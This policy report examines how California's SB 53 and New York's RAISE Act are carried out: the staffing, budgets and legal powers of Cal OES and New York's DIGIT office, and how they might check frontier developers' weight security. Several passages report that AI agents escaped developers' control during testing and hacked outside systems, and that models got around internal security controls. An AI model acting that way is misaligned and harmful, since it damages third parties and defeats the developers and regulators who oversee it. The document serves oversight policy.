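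Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the incident. This is plausible because, for weight theft, for example, SB 1047 required only a higher risk of critical harm, not actual injury. Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's update process is narrower than that suggests. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it need not review the definition of a critical safety incident.

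OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local, but it had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had previously opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security controls. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen incident reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

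### Filings and enforcement since January 2026

There is little public information about whether developers are complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which oversees the subject. At the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Attorney General Rob Bonta has taken the main enforcement action. His office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, which both long predate SB 53 and do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident.

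Bonta is asking for court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court found one violation for each of the 80 incidents Bonta has cited, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently and impose much larger penalties. The court orders could matter more than the penalties because they could require OpenAI to improve its security.

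The investigation also shows what an agency can learn when it can compel answers. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an allegation by Bonta's office that OpenAI nonetheless answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office.

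Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but some are suing under the older Unfair Competition Law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organizations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies.

Cal OES's first annual report should give the public some official information about incidents under SB 53, though the law does not require it to cover the internal-use summaries. A report showing no incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have had none that met the definition or might have failed to report some, and Cal OES has no power to inspect their records to find out which.

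## What cybersecurity staff and money does Cal OES have for this work?

A developer may refuse to show Cal OES how it protects its weights, but if it agreed, Cal OES would need staff who could judge those protections. Governor Newsom asked the legislature for two positions and $618,000 a year for the agency's work under SB 53. Cal OES has many more specialists in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), its cyber threat unit, but they spend their time protecting public bodies and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

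### Money and positions for SB 53

The request appears in the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which sets out some of the Governor's proposals for the budget year that began July 1, 2026. Cal OES would use the money to set up one channel for reports of critical safety incidents and another for developers' confidential summaries. The agenda does not mention analyzing the reports, although SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the ones developers submit. At $309,000 per position, the request probably covers some technology as well as salaries, but the agenda gives no breakdown.

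The Department of Justice and the Department of Technology also asked for money to carry out SB 53. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, enforces the law. The Department of Technology reviews the definitions that determine which developers the law covers, and its request appears in an April agenda from the same Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026).

| State body | Positions requested | Money requested for 2026–27 | Money requested for later years |
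|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $618,000 a year |
| Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $2.1 million a year |
| Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000 for temporary help and consultants, plus the cost of the position | The cost of the position |

The Attorney General would have four times as many positions for SB 53 as Cal OES, which receives the reports. This makes sense if Cal OES's job is to collect information and the Attorney General's is to investigate and sue.

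Cal OES has 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget in the Governor's proposal, most of it for grants and disaster funding. Its SB 53 request was slightly smaller than its request for three positions and $668,000 to help plan for pets in evacuations. Earlier, Cal OES and two partner departments had asked for 17 positions over four years to carry out AB 2355, a 2022 law on cyberattacks against schools, though California has roughly a thousand school districts and only a handful of large AI developers. Two people can probably run an online form and read the few reports those developers are likely to send. They could not also check developers' evidence every year and supervise technical tests, which would need an estimated 6 to 9.5 specialists.

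The bill's fiscal analysis left out Cal OES's costs, an omission the Newsom administration attributed to late amendments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the version before lawmakers was six days old at the time of the hearing. The changes since the committee's earlier vote included sending Cal OES confidential summaries of internal-use risks. The law took effect in January 2026, six months before any of the requested money could arrive, so Cal OES presumably began the work with existing staff.

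The March agenda recommended holding the request open, which means postponing a decision, so it does not show what lawmakers approved. The approved money should be in the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), under item 0690-001-0001. The latest version is the best one to check, because the legislature voted to amend that item on September 1. If the item gives only a total for each program, a better record would be Cal OES's budget change proposal for SB 53, the document in which an agency justifies a request for money. The proposal should also give the job classes of the two positions, which the agenda omits. The job classes matter because an experienced IT specialist could question a developer's account of its network, but a general analyst might not know enough to do so.

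At least one person who has worked on frontier AI policy has joined Cal OES. Michael Chen helped write the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote. According to a note in the report, he did that work at the University of Oxford and is now at Cal OES, but the note does not give his job title or duties. Because the report is about how to implement SB 53, he should be well prepared to read developers' frameworks critically. That experience would be less useful for judging whether a particular data center was secure.

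### What Cal-CSIC does

Cal OES put the portal for SB 53 reports on the web page about its California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). This suggests the center's analysts may see the reports, though Cal OES does not say on the page who reads them.

Section 8586.5 of the Government Code has provided for the center since 2018. The center is meant to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyberattacks that could damage California's economy, critical infrastructure, or public and private computer networks. Cal OES runs it with the Department of Technology, the California Military Department and the Highway Patrol. The Attorney General's office and the Health and Human Services Agency must also send representatives, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* (2022), a request for more money.

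In 2022–23, the four main partners had 24 positions and about $11.5 million for the center. They then asked for $28.7 million a year. The Budget Act of 2023 would show how much they received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), a progress report to the legislature, reports that the center had filled all but two of the 26 positions in that request. The 26 may not include the partners' own staff, since Cal OES already had 12 positions and the progress report mentions 14 additional ones, which add up to 26.

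The center's Cyber Operations Branch investigates attacks and helps victims stop them. In 2021, it received 2,158 tickets, or leads to examine, and about a fifth needed further analysis or a response. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Branch tracks attackers and warns likely targets. In 2021, it published a report almost every working morning for about 1,450 organizations, and by its own count it detected 526 malicious events before they became breaches. A third branch provides technology and administration.

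The workload has since grown. In the year to June 2024, the intelligence branch issued 111 advisories, and its analysts often worked beyond normal hours to answer requests. Cal OES expected that analyzing threats from generative AI would by itself require the branch to triple its output.

Some of Cal-CSIC's work concerns state attackers. Its analysts have written about state-sponsored hackers and given classified briefings, and its responders worked on SolarWinds, a compromise of widely used network software that the US government attributed to Russian intelligence. In March 2026, when a conflict in the Middle East had raised concern about attacks on California, acting director Tina Curry told senators that Cal-CSIC was in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No.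 5* (2026). These contacts could help Cal OES judge whether a developer had prepared for the right attackers, but not whether its defenses worked.

### How well Cal-CSIC performs

The legislature asked for the progress report to see what the center had done with its new money, with measurable results where possible. Most of the measures count activity, such as the number of advisories, which does not show whether anyone acted on them or whether they prevented an attack.

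According to the report, Cal-CSIC held none of the cybersecurity exercises it had planned for the year to June 2024, and the first took place in August 2024. It had not finished a statewide scorecard of cyber risks. Its laboratory for industrial control systems relied on older equipment donated by a single energy utility. But its forensics laboratory had become fully operational and was already helping federal investigators.

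Cal-CSIC also has trouble hiring. Cal OES told lawmakers that the state's job classifications for IT staff had not kept up with the center's needs, and it cited a national survey in which 54 percent of respondents said their pay was not competitive. The center paused hiring in summer 2024 because of state budget cuts, though it kept all its positions. AI security specialists would probably be even harder to recruit, because the center would be competing with the developers for them.

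Legislative staff have criticized Cal OES more sharply over another technical project, replacing California's 911 system, which it expected to finish by 2022 and now plans to finish in 2030. In the March agenda, staff of the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges". A different division of Cal OES runs that project, so the criticism is weak evidence about Cal-CSIC's analysts. But it is a reason to check independently what the agency reports about its own technical work.

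### New AI work at Cal-CSIC

Cal-CSIC's responsibilities for AI are growing, though mostly in areas other than SB 53. AB 979, a separate 2025 law, requires the center to write a guide to help organizations share information about AI-related cyber threats. Counsel Stack's copy of the center's statute gives a deadline of January 1, 2027. The Governor requested two positions at Cal OES and $717,000 in the first year for this guide, more than he requested for the agency's work on SB 53. When lawmakers considered AB 979, Cal OES estimated it would need two limited-term employees with technical AI expertise.

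In August 2026, Newsom called for an AI Cyber Defense Program within Cal-CSIC to protect state systems and critical infrastructure, according to the Escalon Times' *AI cyber defense program now under consideration*. Specialists hired for either project could presumably help Cal OES understand an SB 53 report. But they would mainly defend other organizations against attackers who use AI, and protecting a developer's weights requires different knowledge. For example, they may be able to recognize an AI-written phishing email but never have worked on a cluster of thousands of AI chips.

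### Other state teams

California already pays people to check whether its own agencies' security claims are true. The California Military Department, which includes the National Guard, carries out independent security assessments of state bodies. Cal OES considers these more accurate than agencies' self-assessments because the assessors measure whether an agency has adequately put the required technical controls in place. The assessors could use much of the same method to check a developer's two-person rule for copying weights.

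The Military Department can also lend Cal-CSIC staff when a cyber incident is too big for the center to handle alone. These staff respond to emergencies, so Cal OES could not easily use them for routine annual checks of AI companies.

The Department of Technology's Office of Information Security sets cybersecurity requirements for state agencies. In its request for AB 979 money, the department reported that the office's current staff could not both help with the guide and monitor AI risks to the state. The department also wants to hire a manager for SB 53, who would coordinate its AI safety work with Cal OES, the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency. The Newsom administration lists "technical and risk assessments" of frontier models among the department's duties under SB 53. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee describes these as assessments of the risks that models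 pose to California, so they need not cover how well developers protect the weights.

SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to send any of these teams into a private developer's systems. Cal-CSIC does help private organizations, so a developer could ask for its responders after a hack or, in principle, for an assessment beforehand. A developer might hesitate to request an assessment because the findings could become public. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public-records law but does not mention the findings of a voluntary assessment, so Cal OES would need another legal basis for keeping them secret.

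Even public bodies do not always accept the state's help. When Cal-CSIC set up a program to find weaknesses in the election systems of California's 58 counties, only nine counties requested its services. An AI company with its own large security team would need that help less and have more secrets to protect.

### Which assessments Cal OES's staff could do

Cal OES could do document reviews now, because one person could handle them and developers' frameworks are public. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to read the frameworks, so somebody at the agency would have to decide it was worth doing. The reviewer could compare a developer's framework with its confidential summaries, which outsiders cannot do. If a developer promised strict limits on AI agents' access to weights in its framework but described agents with broad access in a summary, the reviewer could ask about the contradiction.

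With a developer's permission, Cal-CSIC's specialists could do parts of an evidence check. Its forensic analysts examine computers' disks, memory and network traffic, so they should be able to sample access logs and look for signs that someone had altered them. They would find it harder to trace every place where a developer stores or loads its weights, especially in a rented data center. Checking every large developer this way each year would take an estimated four to six full-time employees. If they all came from Cal-CSIC's 26 positions, the center would have fewer people to answer calls from hospitals and water utilities.

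Cal OES could not run a technical test of a developer's weight security with its own staff. The proactive services that Cal-CSIC advertises include scanning the edge of an organization's network for weaknesses, searching the dark web for stolen passwords, and analyzing network traffic. A scan might find an unpatched server that attackers could use to get in, but it would not show whether they could then move through the internal network, get past the two-person rule and copy the weights without setting off an alarm. The list does not include penetration testing, which Cal OES says public bodies can buy from the organization that runs a national information-sharing network.

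Cal OES could hire only a few outside testers, and only if a developer consented. At $10,000 a week for each tester, the entire $618,000 would pay a team of eight for less than eight weeks, about a third of the time allowed earlier for testing one developer.

### Receiving reports and judging security

There is a good case for sending incident reports to an emergency agency. If a developer reported that criminals had used its stolen model to attack a hospital network and that patients were injured, Cal-CSIC could help the hospital remove the intruders, collect evidence to the standard federal investigators require, and warn other hospitals the same day. Cal OES could meanwhile coordinate the police, health agencies and the Military Department, as it does in other disasters. A new agency of AI experts might understand the model better, but it would take years to build these relationships and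 would still have to call Cal OES when people were in danger.

Defenders of the present arrangement could also argue that Cal OES does not need to judge security, because the public and the Attorney General hold developers to their frameworks and Cal OES only has to respond when something goes wrong. This view is consistent with SB 53 and the size of the budget request. But the public cannot inspect a developer's security, and the Attorney General may have no reason to investigate until after a serious failure.

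Cal OES is poorly placed to fill that gap because it has few staff and because Cal-CSIC depends on organizations voluntarily sharing information. Cal-CSIC has tried to earn their trust and has proposed exploring incentives for voluntary reporting, such as priority support. A developer would have reason to be less candid if the unit it called for help could later declare its security inadequate. Cal OES could have separate teams, with separate records, help developers and judge their security, but two SB 53 positions are too few to divide this way.

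Senior officials' attention is also limited. In her overview of the agency at the March hearing, Curry discussed wildfires, floods, delayed federal disaster money, the World Cup and the Olympics, and she called the 911 project a top priority. She mentioned the SB 53 request only as one of three budget changes for recently enacted laws. These are reasonable priorities for an emergency agency, but they make Cal OES's leaders unlikely to spend much time arguing with an AI company about whether its defenses could stop a foreign intelligence service.

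SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable theft also keeps Cal OES from fully using its strengths. If developers had to report stolen weights immediately, Cal-CSIC could warn other developers about the thieves' methods before the thieves used them again.

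## What may New York's DIGIT office demand and do under the RAISE Act?

New York's DIGIT office will receive much the same reports as Cal OES, but it can also register developers, charge them for its costs and write rules. The power to write rules matters most for weight security, because DIGIT might use it to obtain information that developers would otherwise keep private. The RAISE Act does not expressly allow DIGIT to inspect a developer or test its defenses.

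### The office and its place in DFS

DIGIT's powers come from S8828, the chapter amendment that replaced the RAISE Act's original text. The bill, as published by the State Senate, adds sections 1420 to 1429 to New York's General Business Law. Those sections refer to an office within DFS that implements the act and reports to the department's head, the superintendent, but they do not use the name DIGIT.

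Governor Hochul named the office DIGIT and gave it a wider mission. Her office's July 2026 press release, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, described DIGIT as a "central, authoritative body" for digital safety that would first focus on large frontier developers. Its legal powers over those developers still come from the RAISE Act.

### Registration

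A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially.

The statement must identify the company, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. This could help DIGIT spot an investor with ties to a foreign government, who might be able to learn about the developer's defenses from the inside. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so DIGIT would learn much less about its owners.

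One of the contacts must be responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies, but the act does not require the developer to answer those inquiries.

DIGIT designs the form, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could therefore try adding a few questions about weight security, such as who last tested the systems that store the weights. A developer could object that every item the act lists concerns its identity, ownership or contacts, and that lawmakers did not intend a registration form to serve as a security questionnaire. The objection is reasonable, but the act does not limit the form to the listed items.

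### Incident reports and risk summaries

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If engineers found strong evidence on Monday morning that criminals had used stolen weights in an attack that injured people, the report would be due on Thursday morning, even if the company's lawyers didn't confirm it until Friday. California would allow 15 days. As in California, a developer must report imminent danger within 24 hours, but it need not tell DIGIT first.

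The shorter deadline does not apply to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does.

Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, whereas developers in California only have to notify Cal OES of a different one. According to National Law Review, DFS's guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by April 30. As in California, a developer could reasonably leave the risk of theft by outsiders out of these summaries.

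DIGIT must review developers' incident reports. Like Cal OES, it may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, but they must then send DIGIT a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. California's law doesn't require these copies, so only New York is sure to keep receiving the reports.

### Sharing and publishing what DIGIT learns

DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which would include federal agencies and presumably Cal OES. It must also consider sending these documents to New York's Attorney General where appropriate.

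The act exempts both kinds of filing from New York's public-records law. The exemption for summaries cites section 1421 instead of section 1422, under which developers submit them, but a court would probably overlook the mistake. If DIGIT began collecting other evidence, such as the results of penetration tests, the act's exemptions would not clearly cover it. Developers would then rely on the records law's general exemptions, and may be less willing to hand over anything sensitive as a result.

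DIGIT must produce an annual report from January 1, 2028, a year after California's first report is due. The report must include anonymized, combined information about incidents, whatever else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the act that DIGIT recommends. DIGIT could use the report to describe common weaknesses in how developers protect their weights, as long as it did not compromise anyone's cybersecurity. It could also ask lawmakers for the power to inspect.

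### Charges on developers

Large frontier developers must pay DIGIT's operating expenses in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. DFS could, for example, divide the expenses equally or by revenue. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold would pay much less if they were divided by revenue.

Employing the 6 to 9.5 specialists estimated earlier, at $250,000 each, would cost each developer about $300,000 a year if the developers split the cost equally. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.06 percent of that revenue on the charge. The charges could therefore fund a capable team without seriously burdening developers.

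DFS can charge developers only for the direct and indirect costs of "administering the obligations imposed by this article". That plainly covers the cost of reading frameworks and summaries. But the act does not oblige developers to undergo technical tests, so a developer could challenge a charge for hiring penetration testers.

Under the amendment, the state "assesses" developers only in the sense of charging them money. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, published by the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, announced that DIGIT would "assess large frontier developers", which sounds like an evaluation of their safety.

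### Who enforces what

DIGIT can impose penalties only for problems with registration and payment. After notice and a hearing, it may fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. It may also impose a penalty equal to any unpaid charges. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which a company of this size could easily afford. The Paypers reported that when New York opened its registration portal, a spokesperson declined to detail how the state would enforce registration.

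The Attorney General enforces every duty that bears directly on weight security. She may sue a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to publish a required document or send it to DIGIT. The $1 million and $3 million maximums apply to all of these violations. DIGIT cannot bring these cases itself, so if it noticed a developer ignoring its own rule on copying weights, it would have to persuade the Attorney General to act.

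On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to investigators across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit is part of her Economic Justice Division and works closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. In late November, her office was still looking for attorneys to staff it, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

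The unit can also use older laws. The SHIELD Act requires reasonable data security, which is closer to a security standard than anything in the amended RAISE Act. But it protects New Yorkers' personal data, so it would do little for a system that held only model weights.

Whistleblowers may be James's best source of evidence. In September 2026, she urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. An engineer could tell her that a developer's two-person rule had never worked, which DIGIT could not learn by reading the framework. However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own and does not require James to share what she learns with DIGIT.

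### What DIGIT could require by rule

Under section 1429, DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency in keeping with the act's purpose. The section's examples of such requirements include providing information after a critical safety incident and the "transmission" of frontier AI frameworks to the office.

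Lawyers have described the result differently. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". Before lawmakers had settled the final text, Alston & Bird expected DFS to be "setting standards" for safety. According to an article in the New York Law Journal (2025), DFS could regulate developers, but "not with the breadth as the sponsors had hoped for".

On a broad reading, DIGIT could require developers to report or publish almost any information about how they protect their weights. The phrase "including but not limited to" comes before the examples, so the list is not exhaustive. The legislature also found that "standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary because some developers were not providing enough consistent information. The example about frameworks suggests that DIGIT may see more than the public does. Developers already publish their frameworks,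 so sending them to DIGIT would add little unless it received the unredacted text.

Read narrowly, the RAISE Act lets DIGIT write rules about forms, deadlines and unclear terms, but not create major new duties. A developer could point out that "consider" is weaker than "adopt". It could also argue that lawmakers let companies redact their frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, and that DIGIT should not take this protection away.

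The broad reading seems stronger for reports. An agency does not need a law's permission to think about a rule, so "may consider" would have no effect if DIGIT could not adopt one. The right to redact applies when a developer "publishes" a document, and a confidential filing is not a publication. But no court has interpreted the section yet, and the answer may depend on what DIGIT asks for.

DIGIT could most easily justify asking for more detail in the published framework. The act already requires developers to describe their weight security "in detail", and DIGIT could explain what that means. For example, it could require each developer to name the attackers its defenses should stop, give the date and scope of its last outside test, and state whether it treats a model in commercial use as "unreleased". If a developer listed governments among those attackers, the Attorney General could hold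 it to that claim.

Evidence would be harder to get. DIGIT could probably require an annual confidential report summarizing penetration tests and listing unfixed weaknesses. If a developer refused to file it, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had failed to transmit a required document, which carries the $1 million penalty. Raw records, such as a year's access logs, are less obviously a "report". A rule would also have to specify in advance what every developer must send, whereas in a proper evidence check the assessor picks the records and asks further questions.

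DIGIT might also try to close the gap on stolen weights by requiring a separate report whenever someone copies weights without permission, while leaving the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged. This would be useful, but developers would have a good argument that lawmakers deliberately limited reportable thefts to those that injure people.

Even the broad reading does not seem to allow inspections, because an inspection is neither a report nor a publication. DFS can examine banks under the state's banking law, but the RAISE Act does not extend that power to AI developers. DIGIT might argue that it can use the superintendent's general investigative powers under the state's financial laws, but lawmakers put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law and did not mention those powers. A rule requiring inspections would also be hard to enforce, because the act has no penalty for refusing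 them.

DIGIT would face similar trouble if it tried to set a minimum level of security, such as RAND's SL3. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's smoking rules because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make the same argument against DIGIT, especially since lawmakers removed the requirement for "reasonable" protections when they amended the act.

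*National Law Review* describes DFS guidance on registration, filing deadlines and amended reports, but mentions no DFS rule on weight security. If DIGIT proposed one, the notice should appear in the *New York State Register*, where state agencies publish proposed rules.

### The version that passed in June 2025

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made it easier for the state to assess developers' security. It required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" instead of a framework. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the protocol had to describe administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access. It also had to state its requirements specifically enough for someone to readily determine whether the developer had followed them. Many of today's frameworks are too vague to check.

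The bill also prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) noted. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the current maximums.

It is less clear how much outside checking the bill required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit, with a report to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, New York's closest counterpart to Cal OES. It also says developers had to make unredacted protocols available to the division and the Attorney General. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* likewise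 describes audits and access for both authorities. But Willkie's summary describes an annual review of the protocol, which a developer could presumably carry out itself.

These lawyers were probably working from different versions. New York adds a new letter to a bill's number when lawmakers amend and reprint it. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which also lists audit duties, identifies the signed bill as A6453-A. But the 2026 amendment repealed text from A6453-B and its Senate counterpart, S6953-B, so Hochul must have signed the B version. Most likely, lawmakers dropped the audit before the final vote and some summaries kept it. Checking section 1421 of S6953-B would settle whether the audit was dropped and confirm the access provision.

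If the division did have a right to read unredacted protocols, New York gave up a valuable power in the amendment. DIGIT does not automatically receive even the redacted framework, and would need to adopt a rule to get the full text. The amended act does not mention the division, although Hochul included it among the agencies preparing to implement the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

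### Powers in the two states

New York has also set up a research center at Binghamton University that will work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks. The center can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes, so it does not give DIGIT a way to test weight security. The table compares the powers each state has under its law.

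| Power | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Cal OES receives incident reports and internal-use summaries | DIGIT receives both, plus disclosure statements |
| Demand | Cal OES cannot demand further evidence | DIGIT can probably require more reports by rule; its power to demand raw records is doubtful |
| Inspect | No express power | No express power |
| Test | No express power | No express power |
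| Set rules | Cal OES may only designate a federal reporting standard | DIGIT may write rules to implement the act, but probably not set a minimum level of security |
| Fine | Cal OES cannot fine; the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation | DIGIT may fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements; the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

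## What staff and money does the DIGIT office have?

New York has given DIGIT $10.4 million for the fiscal year ending March 31, 2027. The office's only publicly known full-time hire is a lawyer. The state has not said how many people will work there, or how many will know how to secure large computer systems. The budget could pay for a small team of security specialists, but DIGIT could also spend most of it on software, lawyers and general analysts.

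### From proposal to portal

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 already provided for an oversight office. In her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, she proposed DIGIT, an office with broader duties. It would coordinate the state's work on online safety and technology, including its laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and AI chatbots, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Hochul did not explain in the announcement how the office would be organized or what authority it would have.

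A week later Hochul sent lawmakers her budget, which included $21.2 million for DIGIT, and they cut that amount by about half. She signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, while the budget was still under negotiation, so lawmakers settled DIGIT's duties toward AI developers before its funding.

DIGIT got its first full-time employee on September 21 and opened its registration portal seven weeks later, on November 10. People who already worked for the state must therefore have done part of the work on the portal.

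### The $10.4 million

The original source for the budget is the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), dated May 27. It lists $10.4 million for DIGIT under State Operations, the part of the budget that pays for running agencies, and shows a cut of $10.8 million from the governor's request. The numbers for DIGIT are consistent, but the totals for DFS as a whole don't quite add up. Subtracting $10.8 million from the $518.5 million Hochul requested leaves $507.7 million, while the report gives $506 million.

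The report does not explain the cut. One likely reason is that lawmakers also rejected Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. She wanted brokers to register with the state and delete a person's data after a single request. The Senate lists that plan among DFS's proposals, so some of the $21.2 million may have been meant to run it. If so, lawmakers may have cut little or nothing from the work on frontier AI.

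Finance.ua, a Ukrainian financial news site, reported in September that the $10.4 million was for carrying out the RAISE Act and would pay for IT systems and a team to monitor compliance. But the Senate's entry covers the whole office. If DIGIT also takes on social media and chatbots, less of the money will go to overseeing frontier developers.

Neither source divides the money between people and technology. The State Operations appropriation bill, S.9000-D, is the best record to check for this, because New York's appropriation bills normally list staff pay ("personal service") separately from other costs. The DFS entry in the New York State Senate's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026) is the place to look for the number of posts Hochul wanted. For the Education Department, for example, the analysis gives a proposed workforce of 2,934 full-time positions, 18 more than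 the year before.

DIGIT's budget is almost 17 times the $618,000 that Governor Newsom requested for Cal OES's work under SB 53. This somewhat overstates New York's advantage, because DIGIT has to build a registration system that California doesn't need and may have duties beyond frontier AI. DIGIT's budget is only about 2 percent of DFS's State Operations budget.

### Who works there

Marc Gilman is DIGIT's deputy director for the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that he was head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His background suits much of the job, which will require him to decide what "in detail" means in a developer's framework, notice when a company has quietly narrowed a promise, and perhaps draft rules that can survive a lawsuit.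 But if DIGIT is to judge whether a developer's defenses work, someone there will also need to know how to break into a data center, which these tasks don't require.

His title suggests that he will have a director above him, but neither Spangler, in Newsday, nor the local radio station WRFA named one when reporting the appointment. WRFA reported that more full-time staff would join "in the coming weeks and months" but gave no number, and Finance.ua noted that the state had not specified the office's final size.

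The state has not publicized any DIGIT job that requires security engineering or testing skills. Job postings would be the earliest sign of what skills the office is looking for, and New York advertises most state jobs on StateJobsNY. A posting that asked for experience in penetration testing, cloud security or running large clusters of AI chips would be encouraging. A posting for a "cybersecurity policy analyst" would be less so, because someone could do that job well without ever having secured a network. Once people have started work, state payroll records should show their job titles and salaries.

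The Attorney General's office is hiring separately for its ASSET Unit, which will enforce the act. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Like Gilman, she has a legal background. DIGIT might be able to borrow any technical experts she recruits, but they will also have to support the unit's own investigations.

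### Staff from DFS and other agencies

DIGIT can also use existing DFS staff. When Hochul announced Gilman's appointment, WRFA reported that DFS staff with expertise in "technology regulation, cybersecurity, and AI" were already working on the RAISE Act. This is plausible because DFS has a Cybersecurity Division that supervises banks and insurers. But WRFA didn't report how many staff there were or how many had each kind of expertise, so the group could be three lawyers and one security examiner, or twenty engineers. It is also unclear whether they work on the act full time or while also supervising banks. Lawmakers could ask DFS for the numbers at the joint budget hearings they hold each winter.

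DFS is large enough to lend the DIGIT office a few people. In March 2025 it had 1,359 staff and a budget of $345 million, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025). It had hired or promoted more than 1,000 people in three years and set up new units for climate risk and pharmacy benefits, so it has recent experience staffing new subjects. But security engineers who understand frontier AI will be harder to find than financial examiners.

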